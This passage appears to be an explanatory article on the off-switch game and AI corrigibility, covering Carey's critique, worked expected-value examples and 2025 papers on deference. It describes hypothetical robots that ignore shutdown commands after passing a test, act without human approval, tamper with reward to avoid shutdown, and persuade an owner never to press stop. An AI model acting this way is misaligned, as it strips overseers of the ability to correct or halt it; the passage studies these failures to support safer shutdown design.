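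Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, working robots shut down too. A reward equal to what the robot would expect from carrying on works if avoiding the switch has some downside for the robot, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit, such as spare parts.

Milli and colleagues' test for missing features would also miss some faults. Carey imagines a robot whose software mistakenly treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the human orders the good action, the robot records the combined action and predicts her order perfectly. After the test, it always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot passes the test and then ignores every command to shut down.

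### Stopping without judging the human

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that overrides the rest of the system. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its reward function or prior is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not provide one.

On this view, a robot should obey a command to stop without first estimating whether the human is competent. One reason is that the robot's errors may be correlated. If its model leads it to rate a harmful action as good, the same model will also lead it to treat the human's objection as a mistake.

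Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth 2 with 99 percent probability and −50 otherwise, and estimates a 30 percent chance that its owner wrongly thinks it is hostile. It values acting at 1.48 and waiting for her approval at 1.39, so it acts without her approval. If the true probability of harm is 10 percent, acting is worth −3.2 and waiting is worth 1.26. The robot expected to gain 0.09 by acting, but its choice was worth 4.46 less than waiting. If its estimates had been right, a rule that it must always wait would have reduced the expected value by only 0.09.

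The rule can lose more in other cases. In the earlier example with a 50 percent chance of false suspicion, waiting yields 0.75 and acting yields 1.0. Designers can reduce this loss by deciding in advance who may stop the system. A car company can prevent toddlers from using the switch without letting the car judge each adult passenger. The company also has to make stopping safe, since halting in the fast lane is worse than the payoff of 0 that the game assigns to stopping.

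Other recent work also looks for reasons to defer besides uncertainty about the human's goals. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting and asking, and its incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned to expect. An AI trained this way could defer even if it were certain about the human's goals, but only if the designer got the rewards right. The original off-switch game is a special case in which the human always checks and can only permit the action or shut the AI down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a negative result for agents that only maximise expected reward. In its setting, shutdown earns 0 forever, while tampering with the reward locks in more than twice the normal maximum. This supports making deference a separate requirement.

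A robot that has to obey a stop command can still use a second-order model afterwards to interpret the command. In the illustration with q at one third, it would stop, conclude that there was a 50 percent chance the action had been good, and tell its owner what it had been trying to do. She could then decide whether to let it continue. Her mistaken belief would affect what the robot learned from the command but not whether it obeyed.

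Such a rule applies only to commands she gives. A robot that takes her beliefs into account when planning could obey the rule and still persuade her never to tell it to stop. In the original example, her average payoff would then be 1.0, the same as if the robot had no off switch.
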